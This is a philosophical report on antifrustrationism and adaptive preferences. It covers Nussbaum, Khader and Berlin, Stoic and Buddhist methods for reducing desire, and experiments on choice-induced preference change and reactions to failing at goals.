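Deprived people may lose fewer desires than these examples suggest. Another of Nussbaum's subjects, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, and Nussbaum took this as a sign that she had adapted. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues instead that Jayamma saw how things went for other women like her and concluded that getting upset would achieve nothing. In Baber's view, she would gladly have taken a better job if offered one.

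Baber uses "desire" only for felt yearning and treats a preference as a disposition to choose. In these terms, Jayamma had suppressed her desire but kept her preference. Baber reads the fable the same way, because a fox who leaps for the grapes as soon as they come within reach must have preferred them all along. Another of Baber's examples is a dieter who has learned to walk past the cheese counter without craving anything, but who would still be better off with a convincing low-calorie Stilton.

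Antifrustrationists can accept much of this, because frustration in their sense doesn't require yearning. If Jayamma would still choose a better job, she has a frustrated preference even if she doesn't complain. But Baber also counts as preferences what people would choose if they had adequate information, including things they have never heard of. There is always something better that a person would choose, so on this account everyone has innumerable frustrated preferences. This isn't a problem for Baber, who uses preferences only to compare options, but antifrustrationists would have to conclude that every life is very bad.

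The philosopher Serene Khader also warns against treating deprived people as dupes. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she quotes researchers who say that teenage girls in sub-Saharan Africa have trouble finishing school because the girls can't make decisions about their own lives. She says such claims have become a staple of stories about women in the global South.

According to a review of Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, outsiders tend to make three mistakes. They assume that someone making the best of a bad situation prefers it, overlook the trade-offs that other people impose on her, and confuse an unfamiliar way of life with a deprived one. For example, a woman may risk HIV infection by having unprotected sex with her husband because, if she refused, she could lose his income and be in physical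 danger. This doesn't mean that she doesn't care about her health. Khader's explanation also fits some of Sen's widows. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat may want food as much as anyone, but want her children to have it more.

If the woman at risk of HIV still wants to be safe, a correct total of frustration will include that desire. Khader's warning is therefore more of a problem for people who measure frustration by counting complaints than for antifrustrationism itself. But Khader accepts that some people have harmful adaptive preferences. She thinks these people usually fail to want what is good for them in only some areas of life, and that people who want to help can build on the desires that remain.

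Disability raises the opposite worry, that theorists will dismiss contentment they ought to respect. On Nussbaum's account, a preference is adaptive in the bad sense when limited options have led someone to prefer what she should not. Elizabeth Barnes objects that the capability approach treats physical disability as the lack of a basic good, such as bodily health, so its supporters must discount disabled people's testimony that they prefer their lives as they are. Barnes (2009) argues in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* that disability is in no way a sub-optimal feature, even though having a disability can be a harm in a restricted sense.

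An antifrustrationist has no reason to dismiss such people. If a woman who uses a wheelchair does not want to walk, not walking does not frustrate her, and the antifrustrationist need not say which bodies are best. This is an advantage, but the same reasoning applies to a widow who does not want more food. And if the woman in the wheelchair wants to get into the town library, which has steps, then for the antifrustrationist, removing that desire would be as good as building a ramp, other things being equal.

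### Whether adaptive preferences are bad for the people who have them

Donald Bruckner defends many of the adaptive preferences that other philosophers dismiss as irrational. He judges a preference by whether the person would endorse it if she reflected on it, even if she never has. Someone who never got into medical school and has come to love nursing would probably say, if asked, that nursing is worth loving, and it would be strange to tell her that her preference doesn't count because medicine was closed to her. Nussbaum agrees that adaptation is often harmless. She thinks it is often good that adults have given up a childhood dream of being the best opera singer or basketball player in the world, even if they never noticed giving it up.

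Bruckner has to say what kind of reflection is needed, because someone might think for a moment and endorse plainly inconsistent preferences. But if the test required full information about every alternative, hardly any preference would pass. He acknowledges that the notion needs more work.

In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), Rosa Terlazzo suggests that an adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the same person, depending on when in the person's life we assess it. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which can change what a person cares about. Suppose a ten-year-old girl loves mathematics, but her family takes her out of school to help run the household. By thirty, she cares deeply about the household and has no interest in mathematics. Her life may now be better for her than a mathematician's life would be. But at ten, she might have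 been better off with an education that turned her into a woman with different interests. Terlazzo argues that all the most widely defended theories of well-being are compatible with both judgments.

Antifrustrationism seems to allow only half of this. On the momentary count, the woman of thirty has nothing to complain about, as Terlazzo would expect. But when we look ahead from the age of ten, the two lives are also equally good once her love of mathematics has faded, provided that neither contains further frustration. The domestic life may even be better, because a mathematician has theorems she wants to prove and can't. A symmetric theorist could say that the mathematician's life contains more satisfaction. An antifrustrationist can object only to the years in which the girl still missed her lessons.

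### What makes an adaptation bad

Four criteria for a bad adaptation come out of this debate: a hidden cause, a lack of endorsement, unjust options and harm to basic flourishing. Adaptations often meet some of these criteria but not others. The table applies them to the fox and to two women from Colburn's discussion, with some details added. One woman is so poor that she is always hungry. She deliberately acquires a taste for the cheapest food so that she can eat as much as possible, but remains malnourished. The other is the obedient wife. Suppose that both women live under unjust conditions and, on reflection, would approve of how they have changed.

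| Is the adaptation bad? | The fox | The hungry woman | The obedient wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lack of endorsement | Probably | No | No |
| Unjust options | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to basic flourishing | No | Yes | Yes |

The fox's adaptation is not objectionable under the last two criteria, because he has lost only a snack and nobody is to blame for the height of the vine. The hungry woman's is not objectionable under the first two, because she knows exactly what she is doing, although Colburn grants that something may still be wrong with her situation.

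Whichever criterion an antifrustrationist chooses, calling the adaptation bad isn't enough, because the missing desire still adds no frustration to her total. She has to count that desire as though the person still had it, and justify doing so only by the badness of frustration.

A hidden cause is difficult to justify in this way. Colburn cares about hidden causes because of a second value, autonomy, which he understands as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Baber thinks autonomy matters only as a means to satisfying preferences, and adds that self-deception may be a better strategy than character planning because it takes less effort. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences that have hidden causes. Heathwood's defence of artificially aroused desires supports the same conclusion.

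However, an antifrustrationist can take some account of hidden causes through second-order preferences. Most people want not to fool themselves. Sour grapes changes a mind much less thoroughly than deliberate editing does, so it usually leaves this preference in place. If the fox has this preference, his self-deception frustrates it without his knowing, and the momentary count includes that frustration. But the frustration may be slight, and it would give us a reason to end his self-deception, not to fetch him the grapes.

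Endorsement fits antifrustrationism better, since it depends only on the person's own attitudes. If someone wishes she had not lost a desire, that wish is frustrated and already counts. If she has no such wish but would reject the change on reflection, an antifrustrationist has to count a preference she doesn't yet have. This complicates the theory, but the frustration of preferences is still the only thing that counts as bad. However, the criterion doesn't protect people who have adapted so completely that they approve of the result, such as the obedient wife.

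The third criterion, unjust options, needs an account of what people are owed. An antifrustrationist can't derive one from frustration, since a society in which everyone has adapted to oppression might contain very little frustration. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* separates questions of justice from questions of welfare. A preference may be a poor guide to what is good for a person, as the fox's is, or only to what she is entitled to. A widow's preference for putting her children's meals first may be rational and reflect her interests, yet she may still be entitled to as much health care as a widower. An antifrustrationist could accept this as a principle of justice alongside her theory of value, as she could a right not to be tampered with, but a negative preference utilitarian couldn't.

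Nussbaum and Khader appeal to the last criterion. Nussbaum thinks it matters whether people come to want the right things. She observes that nobody would have praised an Indian women's organisation's educational videos if they had taught women to hide in the house all day. Her account risks circularity, because she hopes that people with reliable preferences can agree on a list of central goods, but seems to regard preferences as reliable only if they favour the goods on the list. Khader uses a vaguer idea of flourishing, which outsiders are supposed to refine together with the people they want to help. On her definition, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it arises in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and we believe the person might give it up after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions.

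The last part of Khader's definition is the only one about what people would want, and the only one an antifrustrationist could use without adding a second value. But that part wouldn't give her a reason to persuade anyone. If the women in the village have truly stopped wanting a well, persuading them to want one creates 500 units of frustration, and digging the well afterwards only brings the total back to 0.

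Dale Dorsey argues that adaptation is a red herring, and that when an adaptive preference is objectionable, something else explains why. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some of these preferences involve a distinctive error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. But even if the village women stopped wanting a well because of such an error, they no longer want one. To say they are still missing something, an antifrustrationist would have to count a desire they don't have, or accept that clean water is good for them whether or not they want it.

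## Stoic and Buddhist training to change one's own desires

Unlike the women in the village, who never decided to stop wanting clean water, Elster's character planners choose to want less, and the Stoics and Buddhists among them left detailed instructions for doing so. They teach that someone with an unmet desire may do better to change the desire than to pursue its object, so they can look like early antifrustrationists. Fehige thinks comparing his doctrine with the teachings of the Buddha and the Stoics would be instructive, but he says they differ in important respects and leaves the comparison for another occasion.

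### Epictetus's instructions for beginners

Epictetus spent his youth in slavery and later ran a school of Stoic philosophy around the start of the second century CE. His student Arrian condensed his teaching into a short manual, *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus*. In its first section, Epictetus says that our opinions, pursuits, desires and aversions are up to us, whereas our bodies, property and reputations are not.

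This is a narrower idea of control than the everyday one. Dana can eat well and see a doctor and still fall ill, so her health is not up to her, but how she judges her situation and what she chooses to do about it are. Epictetus calls this capacity to choose *prohairesis*, or volition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends assuming, at least provisionally, that he took his interest in it from the early Stoics and gave it more emphasis.

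The next step is to withdraw desire from whatever is not up to us. In the second section, Epictetus reasons that a desire aims at getting its object, so anyone who wants what chance or other people can withhold can be disappointed. He later adds that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master. Beginners have to go further and suspend all desire for now. Virtue is up to them and worth desiring, but they cannot yet attain it, so even that desire would frustrate them.

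This doesn't stop beginners from acting. *Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics* points out that Epictetus tells them to keep using aversion, along with impulses towards and away from things. To desire something, in his strict sense, is to regard it as good, and Dana can go to work and cook dinner without regarding either that way.

People can't usually drop a desire just by deciding to, so Epictetus also has to explain how anyone could withdraw one. His explanation, in the fifth section of the Enchiridion, is that our judgements about things disturb us, not the things themselves. If death were terrible, he argues, Socrates would have found it so. This doesn't follow, since Socrates might have been wrong about death. But the example does show that people can react differently to the same event because they judge it differently.

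The Stoics held that a passionate desire is a kind of judgement that something is good and worth pursuing. In the 1931 translation of Cicero's *De Finibus*, a dialogue from 45 BCE, the Stoic spokesman calls emotions such as fear and lust "mere fancies and frivolous opinions". If that is right, a person can correct a desire as she would any other mistaken opinion.

Suppose Dana consults a Stoic teacher about her longing for a house by the sea. He grants that the house would be pleasant, but argues that happiness depends only on virtue and that a house can't make her more just or courageous. If she fully accepts this, she no longer judges living inland to be a misfortune, so she stops longing for the house.

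Desires often survive a change of mind. A smoker can be certain that cigarettes are bad for him and still crave one. The Stoics would say that he hasn't fully taken in what he claims to believe, which is why Epictetus's *Handbook* consists largely of exercises. Epictetus tells his readers to start small, by reminding themselves that a favourite cup is only a cup and could break. When a neighbour's cup breaks, we say that these things happen, and he wants us to learn to say the same about our own. He also advises us to picture the splashing, pushing and stealing at the public baths before we go, and to resolve both to bathe and to keep our minds in order. Then if somebody splashes us, only the bathing is at risk.

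The eighth section contains Epictetus's most extreme advice, which is to wish for things to happen as they do happen. Following it means forming new desires as well as giving up old ones, and the result seems similar to what Zinke's preference adjustment machine would produce. But Epictetus gives a reason for the new desires, whereas the machine would produce them without one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)*, the learner accepts fate as coming from a divine intelligence that makes the world the best possible. If there is such an intelligence, someone who wishes that events had gone differently is making a mistake. A reader who doesn't believe in providence has much less reason to follow this advice, although she could still distinguish what is up to her from what isn't.

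Epictetus also doesn't expect anyone to know beforehand what fate has decided. In the *Discourses*, Arrian's longer record of his teaching, he quotes the early Stoic Chrysippus, who said he would keep choosing what suited his nature, such as health, as long as the future was unclear. But if he knew he was fated to be ill now, he would seek illness. So a Stoic with a treatable disease should try to get well, and accept the outcome once she knows it.

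### How a Stoic can choose health without thinking it good

A Stoic can have reason to see a doctor even though she doesn't consider health a good. Cicero's spokesman for the Stoics, the Roman senator Cato, says that some indifferent things have enough value for us to prefer them to their opposites, including health, wealth, sound senses and freedom from pain. The Stoics called these preferred indifferents. Aristo, one of the early Stoics, concluded instead that everything except virtue and vice is absolutely indifferent. Cato replies that this would throw the whole of life into confusion and leave wisdom with nothing to do. Zeno, the school's founder, took the Greek term for "preferred" from the royal court, where people might speak of promoting a minister but never the king. Virtue corresponds to the king, and health to a high-ranking minister.

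The Stoics held that goods differ in kind from things like health and wealth. Cicero has Cato say that these things would not become goods however much their value increased. So no amount of them could compensate for acting unjustly or make a virtuous person happier.

Cato illustrates the right attitude with the example of someone aiming a spear or an arrow at a target. The archer's ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim straight. He would choose to hit the target, but that is not his ultimate desire, since a gust of wind might carry the arrow off after a perfect shot. Similarly, a Stoic parent who does everything she can to keep her child well has achieved her end even if the child falls ill.

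Critics since antiquity have found this puzzling, because an archer who didn't care where the arrow went would seem to have no reason to aim carefully. The Stoics answer that the target has some value, which gives the archer a reason to aim at it, but that his happiness depends only on how he aims.

In this report's terms, a successful Stoic still has preferences about things that are not up to her. If Dana's training goes well, her wish to live by the sea might drop in strength from 3 to 1. She would move if a suitable house came up, but she no longer pines for one. An antifrustrationist would count even this weaker, unsatisfied wish as bad, and would think it better still if she stopped caring where she lived. A Stoic would say that nothing bad has happened to Dana and that her remaining preference is entirely appropriate.

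The Stoics also advised acting "with reservation". Seneca says that the wise person undertakes everything on the understanding that he will succeed unless something prevents it. According to an ancient summary of Stoic ethics, nothing happens to such a person against his inclination. Brennan notes in *Reservation in Stoic Ethics* that the scholar Brad Inwood made this idea central to his account of Stoic psychology but left some details open.

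On the simplest reading, reservation changes what a person wants. Dana, for example, goes from wanting to live by the sea to wanting to live by the sea unless something prevents it. Nothing can frustrate the new desire, because if the bank refuses her a mortgage, something has prevented her from living there. An antifrustrationist should welcome this change. But since a refusal would satisfy the desire as well as a house would, the desire gives Dana no reason to fill in the mortgage application carefully.

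More plausibly, Dana still prefers the house and keeps in mind that she may not get it. This fits Seneca's remark that nothing unexpected happens to the wise man, because he has already considered that something might get in his way. On this reading, reservation protects Dana from shock and distress but not from frustration in the antifrustrationist's sense.

### Craving in the Buddha's first discourse

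Buddhist training also relies on a diagnosis of what goes wrong when people want things. According to tradition, the Buddha gave his first discourse to five ascetics. He rejected both sensual indulgence and self-mortification, which he had tried himself, and then set out four truths. The first is that there is *dukkha*, usually translated as "suffering" or "unsatisfactoriness". The second is that dukkha arises from craving (*tanha*, literally "thirst"), and the third is that it ends when craving ends. The fourth is that an eightfold path of right understanding, ethical conduct and meditation leads to that end. He gave his listeners a task for each truth, which were to understand dukkha, abandon craving, experience the end of dukkha and develop the path.

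The Buddha's examples of dukkha include not getting what one wants, but also ageing, illness and separation from what one loves. People who have everything they want will still face dukkha, because nothing they have will last. The Buddha also distinguishes craving for sensual pleasure, for continued existence and for non-existence. A person who longs to be dead to be free of her desires is therefore still craving. Dying would not help her either, because in Buddhist belief craving leads to rebirth.

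Other early discourses describe how craving arises, in a chain of twelve links that begins with ignorance. The most relevant links here are contact, feeling, craving and clinging, in that order. Suppose Dana sees a photograph of a beach. Contact is the meeting of her eyes, the picture and her awareness of it. A pleasant feeling follows, then craving, as she thinks that she must live there. Clinging comes when she builds plans around the idea and starts to see herself as someone who belongs by the sea. She then feels that she is losing a year of her real life for every year she spends inland.

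Buddhist training tries to break the link between feeling and craving. In meditation, Dana would practise noticing the pleasant feeling as a feeling and watching it come and go without acting on it. With enough practice, she is supposed to see for herself that such feelings don't last, that nothing they attach to can satisfy her for good, and that she has no fixed self that the sea could complete. Craving depends on not seeing these things, so seeing them is meant to end it.

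A Buddhist who has finished the training can still feel physical pain, such as toothache. The Buddha compares an untrained person in pain to someone hit by two arrows, the first being the pain and the second her distress about it. A trained person is hit only by the first.

She can also still have aims. The Pali texts, the oldest complete collection of Buddhist scriptures, often use another word, *chanda*, for the wish to do something. Right effort, one part of the eightfold path, involves arousing chanda to develop good states of mind and abandon bad ones. The Thai scholar-monk P. A. Payutto distinguishes tanha from chanda, which he describes as a wholesome desire for what is truly beneficial. But the texts also use chanda for sensual desire, and in one discourse the Buddha tells a village headman that chanda is the root of suffering. So a desire called chanda may or may not be harmless,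 depending on whether the person clings to what she wants.

The Buddha's life is the best evidence that Buddhist training did not aim to eliminate all desire. According to tradition, he taught out of compassion for forty-five years after his awakening. One discourse describes him teaching students who won't listen. He isn't pleased, but he remains mindful and unmoved. If he wanted them to understand, his desire was frustrated in the sense used here, but he didn't suffer from it.

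### Wanting to stop wanting

Buddhist training seems to face a paradox. Someone who wants to be free of desire still has a desire, but if she stops wanting to be free, she has no reason to continue training. A. L. Herman, in *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1979), argued that wanting to end all desire only replaces one desire with another. He thought the solution was to recognise this, since a person who sees that she can't end desire by wanting to may let go of it.

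A Buddhist could reply more simply that the goal is to end craving, and that wanting to end craving needn't itself be a craving. Dana may decide to meditate every morning much as she decides to brush her teeth. Some meditators do crave progress, compare themselves with others and despair after a bad week. They must then give up their desire to be free as well, which is difficult in practice but not contradictory.

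An older reply works even if the desire for freedom is of the same kind as other desires. In one of the Pali discourses, a brahmin called Unnabha objects that nobody could get rid of desire by means of desire, because the task would never end. In response to questions from Ananda, the Buddha's attendant, Unnabha agrees that he had wanted to come to the park where they are talking, and that this desire subsided when he arrived. Ananda says that the desire for liberation likewise subsides when a person attains it. She therefore doesn't need a further desire to remove it.

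The reply shows that the goal is coherent, but pursuing it can still add to a person's frustration. Suppose Dana, with her frustrated wishes for the sea and for Portuguese, also comes to want to be rid of both longings, with strength 4. On the momentary count, her frustration rises from 5 to 9 when she begins. If she succeeds, it falls to 0, but if she keeps trying and failing, she would have been better off not starting. Epictetus seems to have seen this danger when he told beginners to postpone even their desire for virtue. Experiments on goal disengagement have begun to test whether people who let go of goals feel better.

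### Berlin's inner citadel

Isaiah Berlin made the best-known attack on this kind of training in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. He describes a man who can't get what he wants and so decides to want only what he can be sure of. A tyrant threatens to take his property, imprison him or kill those he loves. If the man no longer cares about any of these, the tyrant has no hold over him. Berlin calls this a strategic retreat into an "inner citadel" of reason, where nobody can touch him, and attributes the strategy to ascetics, Stoics and Buddhist sages, among others.

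Berlin compares eliminating a desire to cutting off a wounded leg. The wounded man can free himself from pain either by healing the wound or by cutting off the leg. If he trains himself to want nothing that requires a leg, he won't miss the one he lost. Berlin is criticizing the doctrine that "a desire eliminated, or successfully resisted, is as good as a desire satisfied", which he calls a sublime but unmistakable form of sour grapes. This doctrine is very close to the antifrustrationist's scoring rule.

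Berlin argues that if liberty meant being able to do what one wishes, a man could free himself by having fewer wishes, and a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to want the life he had designed for them. Berlin thinks this would be the opposite of political freedom. A man who locks himself indoors to escape an enemy may be freer than if he had been caught, but not freer than if he had beaten the enemy. And if a person really wanted to remove everything through which the world could hurt him, he would logically end in suicide. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), Berlin added that freedom is the absence of obstacles to possible choices and not simply the absence of frustration, so removing a desire does not make a person freer.

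A Stoic can accept nearly all of this. She doesn't claim that training makes prisoners politically free, and Berlin allows that self-denial can bring integrity, serenity and spiritual strength. The remaining dispute is whether this serenity depends on self-deception or on cutting away part of oneself.

The wounded leg is a poor comparison for Stoic teaching. In Cicero's dialogue, Cato says that everyone, given the choice, would prefer sound limbs to maimed ones, even if the maimed ones worked just as well. So a Stoic with a wounded leg has it treated, and differs from other patients only in how she takes it if the treatment fails. Epictetus, who was lame according to ancient reports, taught that lameness hinders the leg but not the ability to choose. The Buddha opened his first discourse by warning against self-mortification, and he counted the longing for non-existence as a form of craving.

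The charge of sour grapes is harder to answer, but the fox changes his mind only about the grapes he can't reach, while a Stoic has to think the same about those and the grapes she is already eating. Epictetus, for example, tells his readers to remember that their favourite cup may break. He gives the same advice about their wives and children, which shows both that he is consistent and how much he is asking. The Stoic also still thinks the grapes are sweet, but she doesn't believe that sweetness is what makes a life good.

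This reply is only as strong as the Stoic theory of value. If losing a child really is bad, then someone who has learned not to mind has lost touch with the facts. In Philosophy Break's *Life is Hard, by Kieran Setiya*, Setiya similarly objects that accepting unfortunate conditions can be a failure to acknowledge how bad they are, and that we sometimes have to rail even against things we can't control. Berlin suggests that the retreat inwards tends to appeal to people when the world is especially cruel or unjust, as in Greece after the Macedonian conquest and in Germany after the Thirty Years War. This doesn't show that the Stoics were wrong about value, but it gives people in such circumstances a reason to be suspicious of how welcome they find Stoic conclusions.

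### Where the traditions differ from antifrustrationism

The table sets the two kinds of training beside antifrustrationism on the momentary count.

| | Stoic training | Buddhist training | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes whose desires? | Learners change their own | Learners change their own | It makes no difference |
| Are consent and understanding part of the method? | Yes | Yes | No |
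| Which desires are the target? | Those that treat externals as good | Craving, satisfied or not | Frustrated preferences |
| Does true judgement matter? | Yes | Yes | Only as a means |
| Is anything positively good? | Virtue | Disputed | No |

Because their targets differ from the antifrustrationist's, Stoics and Buddhists would change some desires that add nothing to a person's total frustration. Suppose a man loves being rich and will be rich until he dies. An antifrustrationist finds nothing to change, because the man's desire is satisfied. A Stoic thinks the man is as badly mistaken as a poor man who is miserable about his poverty, and Cicero's Cato treats delight in such things as an emotion on a par with fear and sorrow. A Buddhist would add that the man is clinging to something he will lose at death, if not before. Both would also leave some frustrated desires alone, such as the Buddha's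 wish that his students would listen.

Both methods also require true judgement, which antifrustrationism does not. If a pill made Dana indifferent to the sea without changing what she thought about it, a Stoic would say that she had gained nothing, since she would be no wiser. A Buddhist would say that she was still ignorant and that her ignorance would produce new cravings. An antifrustrationist would say that the pill had completely solved the problem of that desire.

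This gives the traditions an advantage under Parfit's suggestion that a past desire stops mattering if the person no longer thinks its object worth wanting. With that exception, the lasting count leaves out the wishes Dana gave up through Stoic training, because the training worked by changing her mind about the worth of what she had wished for, but it still includes wishes that the pill removed.

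Fehige denies that anything is positively good, whereas the Stoics think that virtue is good and makes its possessor happy. The wise person's emotional life is also supposed to be better than ours, not merely emptier. She has three "good feelings" in place of the ordinary passions: wish instead of desire, joy instead of pleasure, and caution instead of fear. Nothing replaces distress, because she never judges that something bad has happened to her.

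Buddhism may be closer to antifrustrationism here. Daniel Breyer, a philosopher who studies Buddhist thought, reads the Pali tradition as holding that well-being consists in the end of dukkha, and that other things are good for us only so far as they contribute to that. On this reading, as on Fehige's view, the best possible state is one in which nothing is wrong. But the Pali texts also call nirvana, the state in which craving has ended, the highest happiness, which can suggest that it is more than the absence of anything wrong. And even on Breyer's reading, dukkha is more than a mismatch between desires and facts. If a man's treasured letters have burned without his knowing, an antifrustrationist would say he is already worse off, whereas a Buddhist would be concerned about his attachment to the letters whether or not they had burned.

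Frankl described concentration camp prisoners who lay on their bunks and seemed to want nothing. Neither Stoics nor Buddhists have to admire this condition. An antifrustrationist who counts only the desires a person has at the moment can't distinguish it from a sage's, if the prisoners really had no desires left. A Stoic can, because a sage still judges and acts well, and Buddhists list dullness among the hindrances to meditation. A sage would also behave differently, getting up, washing and looking after the others.

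### Changing oneself and changing others

Despite these differences, the traditions offer an antifrustrationist some support. For more than two thousand years, thoughtful people have chosen to give up desires they could have kept pursuing, and have regarded their lives as better for it. This is some evidence that losing a desire is not always a poor substitute for fulfilling it. It also fits Zinke's view that the teenage Ann ought to adapt her own preference for being a pop star if she has no chance of becoming one.

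But Stoic and Buddhist training provides evidence about people who chose to change. Someone may fast for a month because she thinks it will do her good, but that doesn't mean others may withhold her food for a month. The fast is acceptable largely because she chose it. A person who trains herself to want less usually has a second-order preference to be rid of certain desires, knows roughly what the training involves, and can stop if she comes to doubt it. None of this is true when someone else removes a person's desires without asking.

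Another person also couldn't carry out the Stoic method for Dana. If her longing for the sea is a judgement, ending it in the Stoic way means coming to judge differently for reasons she thinks are good. A teacher can offer her arguments but can't judge for her. According to a Gresham College lecture, the Stoics thought even arguments must wait for the right time, because reasoning with people too early is like striking an open wound. Epictetus advises sympathising aloud with a grieving parent, and weeping too if that is appropriate, while privately remembering that a judgement is causing the grief.

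Epictetus's distinction between what is up to us and what isn't also counts against trying to manage other people's desires, because what another person wants is up to her. He says that anyone who wishes his servant to have no faults is a fool, because he is trying to control what isn't his to control.

Buddhist stories are less clear-cut. The Buddha's kinsman Nanda became a monk but couldn't stop thinking about a woman he had left behind. The Buddha took him to a heaven full of nymphs far more beautiful than her and promised them to him if he kept up his training. Nanda trained hard, and the other monks mocked him for practising for wages. Eventually he reached awakening, lost interest in the nymphs and released the Buddha from the promise. The Buddha had deliberately replaced one of Nanda's desires with another, apparently without explaining why. Still, Nanda had already chosen the monastic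 life, and his own insight ended his craving. At most, the story may justify a teacher in using some guile with a willing student.

Berlin traces a line from the retreat to the inner citadel to Kant's idea that people are free when they obey laws they give themselves. On Kant's view, he says, nothing is worse than treating people as material for a benevolent reformer to shape. He condemns all "thought control and conditioning" as a denial of what makes people human. The ideal of self-mastery that leads some people to give up their own desires is therefore also a reason not to tamper with other people's.

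An antifrustrationist can't derive this result from the badness of frustration alone. On the momentary count, Dana's total ends at 0 whether she loses her two longings through years of training or through a drug that somebody puts in her tea, as long as the drug also removes any wish it would frustrate. The drug may even score better, because it spares her the frustration she would feel during the years of training. Zinke extends her doubt about the Preference Principle to a rule that would permit deliberate but not unconscious adaptation. The same doubt applies to a rule that allows people to change only their own desires. An antifrustrationist can adopt such a rule, but she needs a reason other than the badness of frustration.

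## What experiments show about giving up goals

Epictetus thought that people could train themselves to want less and would be better off for it. Psychologists have tested more modest versions of both claims. They have measured what people think of things they turned down or failed to get, and asked whether people who readily abandon hopeless goals feel better than those who don't.

The results are hard to interpret because nobody can observe a desire directly. Suppose Dana once rated a house by the sea 9 out of 10 and now rates it 6. She might want it less, she might want it as much as ever and be hiding her disappointment, or she might now expect, rightly or wrongly, to enjoy living there less. Her frustration has fallen only if she wants the house less.

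### Rating, choosing and rating again

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm published an experiment in which people rated household appliances, chose between two of them, and then rated them again. On average, they rated the appliance they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. Psychologists call this spreading, and for half a century they usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having conflicting thoughts or actions. Someone who has turned down a good toaster can feel better by deciding it wasn't so good.

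Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change, because rankings are imprecise and choices reveal what people really prefer. Suppose 100 people rank fifteen art prints, choose between the prints they ranked 7th and 9th, and then rank all fifteen again. Seventy of them prefer the print they ranked 7th. The other thirty prefer the one they ranked 9th and put the two in the wrong order. If everyone chooses the print they prefer and ranks the prints correctly the second time, the seventy leave both prints where they were. The thirty swap them, so the chosen print rises two places and the rejected one falls two, a spread of 4. The average spread across all 100 people is 1.2 places.

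Comparing these people with a group that ranks the prints twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem. Researchers often dropped anyone who chose their lower-ranked print, about a quarter of participants. They couldn't drop the same sort of people from the comparison group because they didn't know what its members would have chosen.

Chen and Risen's solution was to have everyone choose, but half of them only after the second ranking. Eighty students at the University of Chicago ranked fifteen postcard-sized prints by artists such as Monet and Kandinsky. Those who chose between their 7th and 9th prints before ranking them again showed an average spread of 2.20 places. Those who chose afterwards showed a spread of 1.75, even though they hadn't known they would have to choose. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

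These students made a dozen choices and expected to receive only one of the posters, so they may have had little to rationalise. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last. About half of the apparent effect came from preferences that the choice revealed, and the remaining difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

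Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that a theorem Chen and Risen had used to support their argument is false as stated, although it holds in a particular case. But the experimental results don't depend on the theorem. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies that used the old design.

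Enough researchers corrected the design to allow a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that unpublished negative results explained it. The difference of one place in Chen and Risen's second experiment works out to about 0.38 standard deviations, so a typical effect is about one place in a ranking of fifteen, counting both the rise of the chosen print and the fall of the rejected one.

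So choosing probably does change what people prefer, but only a little. It also seems to change their later choices, not just their ratings. Johansson et al. (2013) used a trick called choice blindness, in which an experimenter asks people which of two faces they find more attractive, then secretly hands them the other one as if they had picked it. When the participants saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to choose the faces they had first rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive. Chen and Risen's explanation doesn't fit this result, because the participants' original choices had shown that they preferred the other face in each pair.

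For an antifrustrationist, the spread matters only so far as the student wants the rejected print less, because thinking more highly of the one she is taking home doesn't reduce her frustration. A print can also drop in a ranking because others have risen, so a lower rank doesn't prove that she wants it less. In any case, she was never very frustrated. She gave up a middling print for another that she liked about as much, which is very different from Dana giving up the sea.

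### Failing first and succeeding later

Elster's fox never gets the grapes, so we can't find out whether he would have enjoyed them. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent arranged for their participants to reach their goal after all. According to Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, they ran six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States, including two preregistered replications.

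Sjåstad describes the procedure in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* Participants took a practice version of a cognitive test. The experimenters then told a random half that they had scored in the bottom 20% and the rest that they had scored in the top 20%. Everyone predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would be if they came in the top 10% on the real test. Those told they had done badly predicted less happiness, pride and gratitude. They also said their performance had little to do with who they were or with their future success. When participants later received a top score on the real test, both groups were equally happy, and those told they had done badly in practice were much happier than they had predicted.

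Early failure had therefore lowered people's forecasts of their joy without lowering the joy itself. Whether it also lowered their desire to do well depends partly on what a desire is. On the pleasure-based theory, they seem to have wanted a top score all along, and anyone who had missed it would have been as frustrated as ever. This fits Baber's reading of the fable, in which the fox never stops preferring the grapes. On the action-based theory, the desire may have weakened, since people who expect little joy from success may not try very hard. Sjåstad worries that this will make them give up too early. The desire may also have faded until the good news revived it, and a happiness rating taken afterward can't rule that out.

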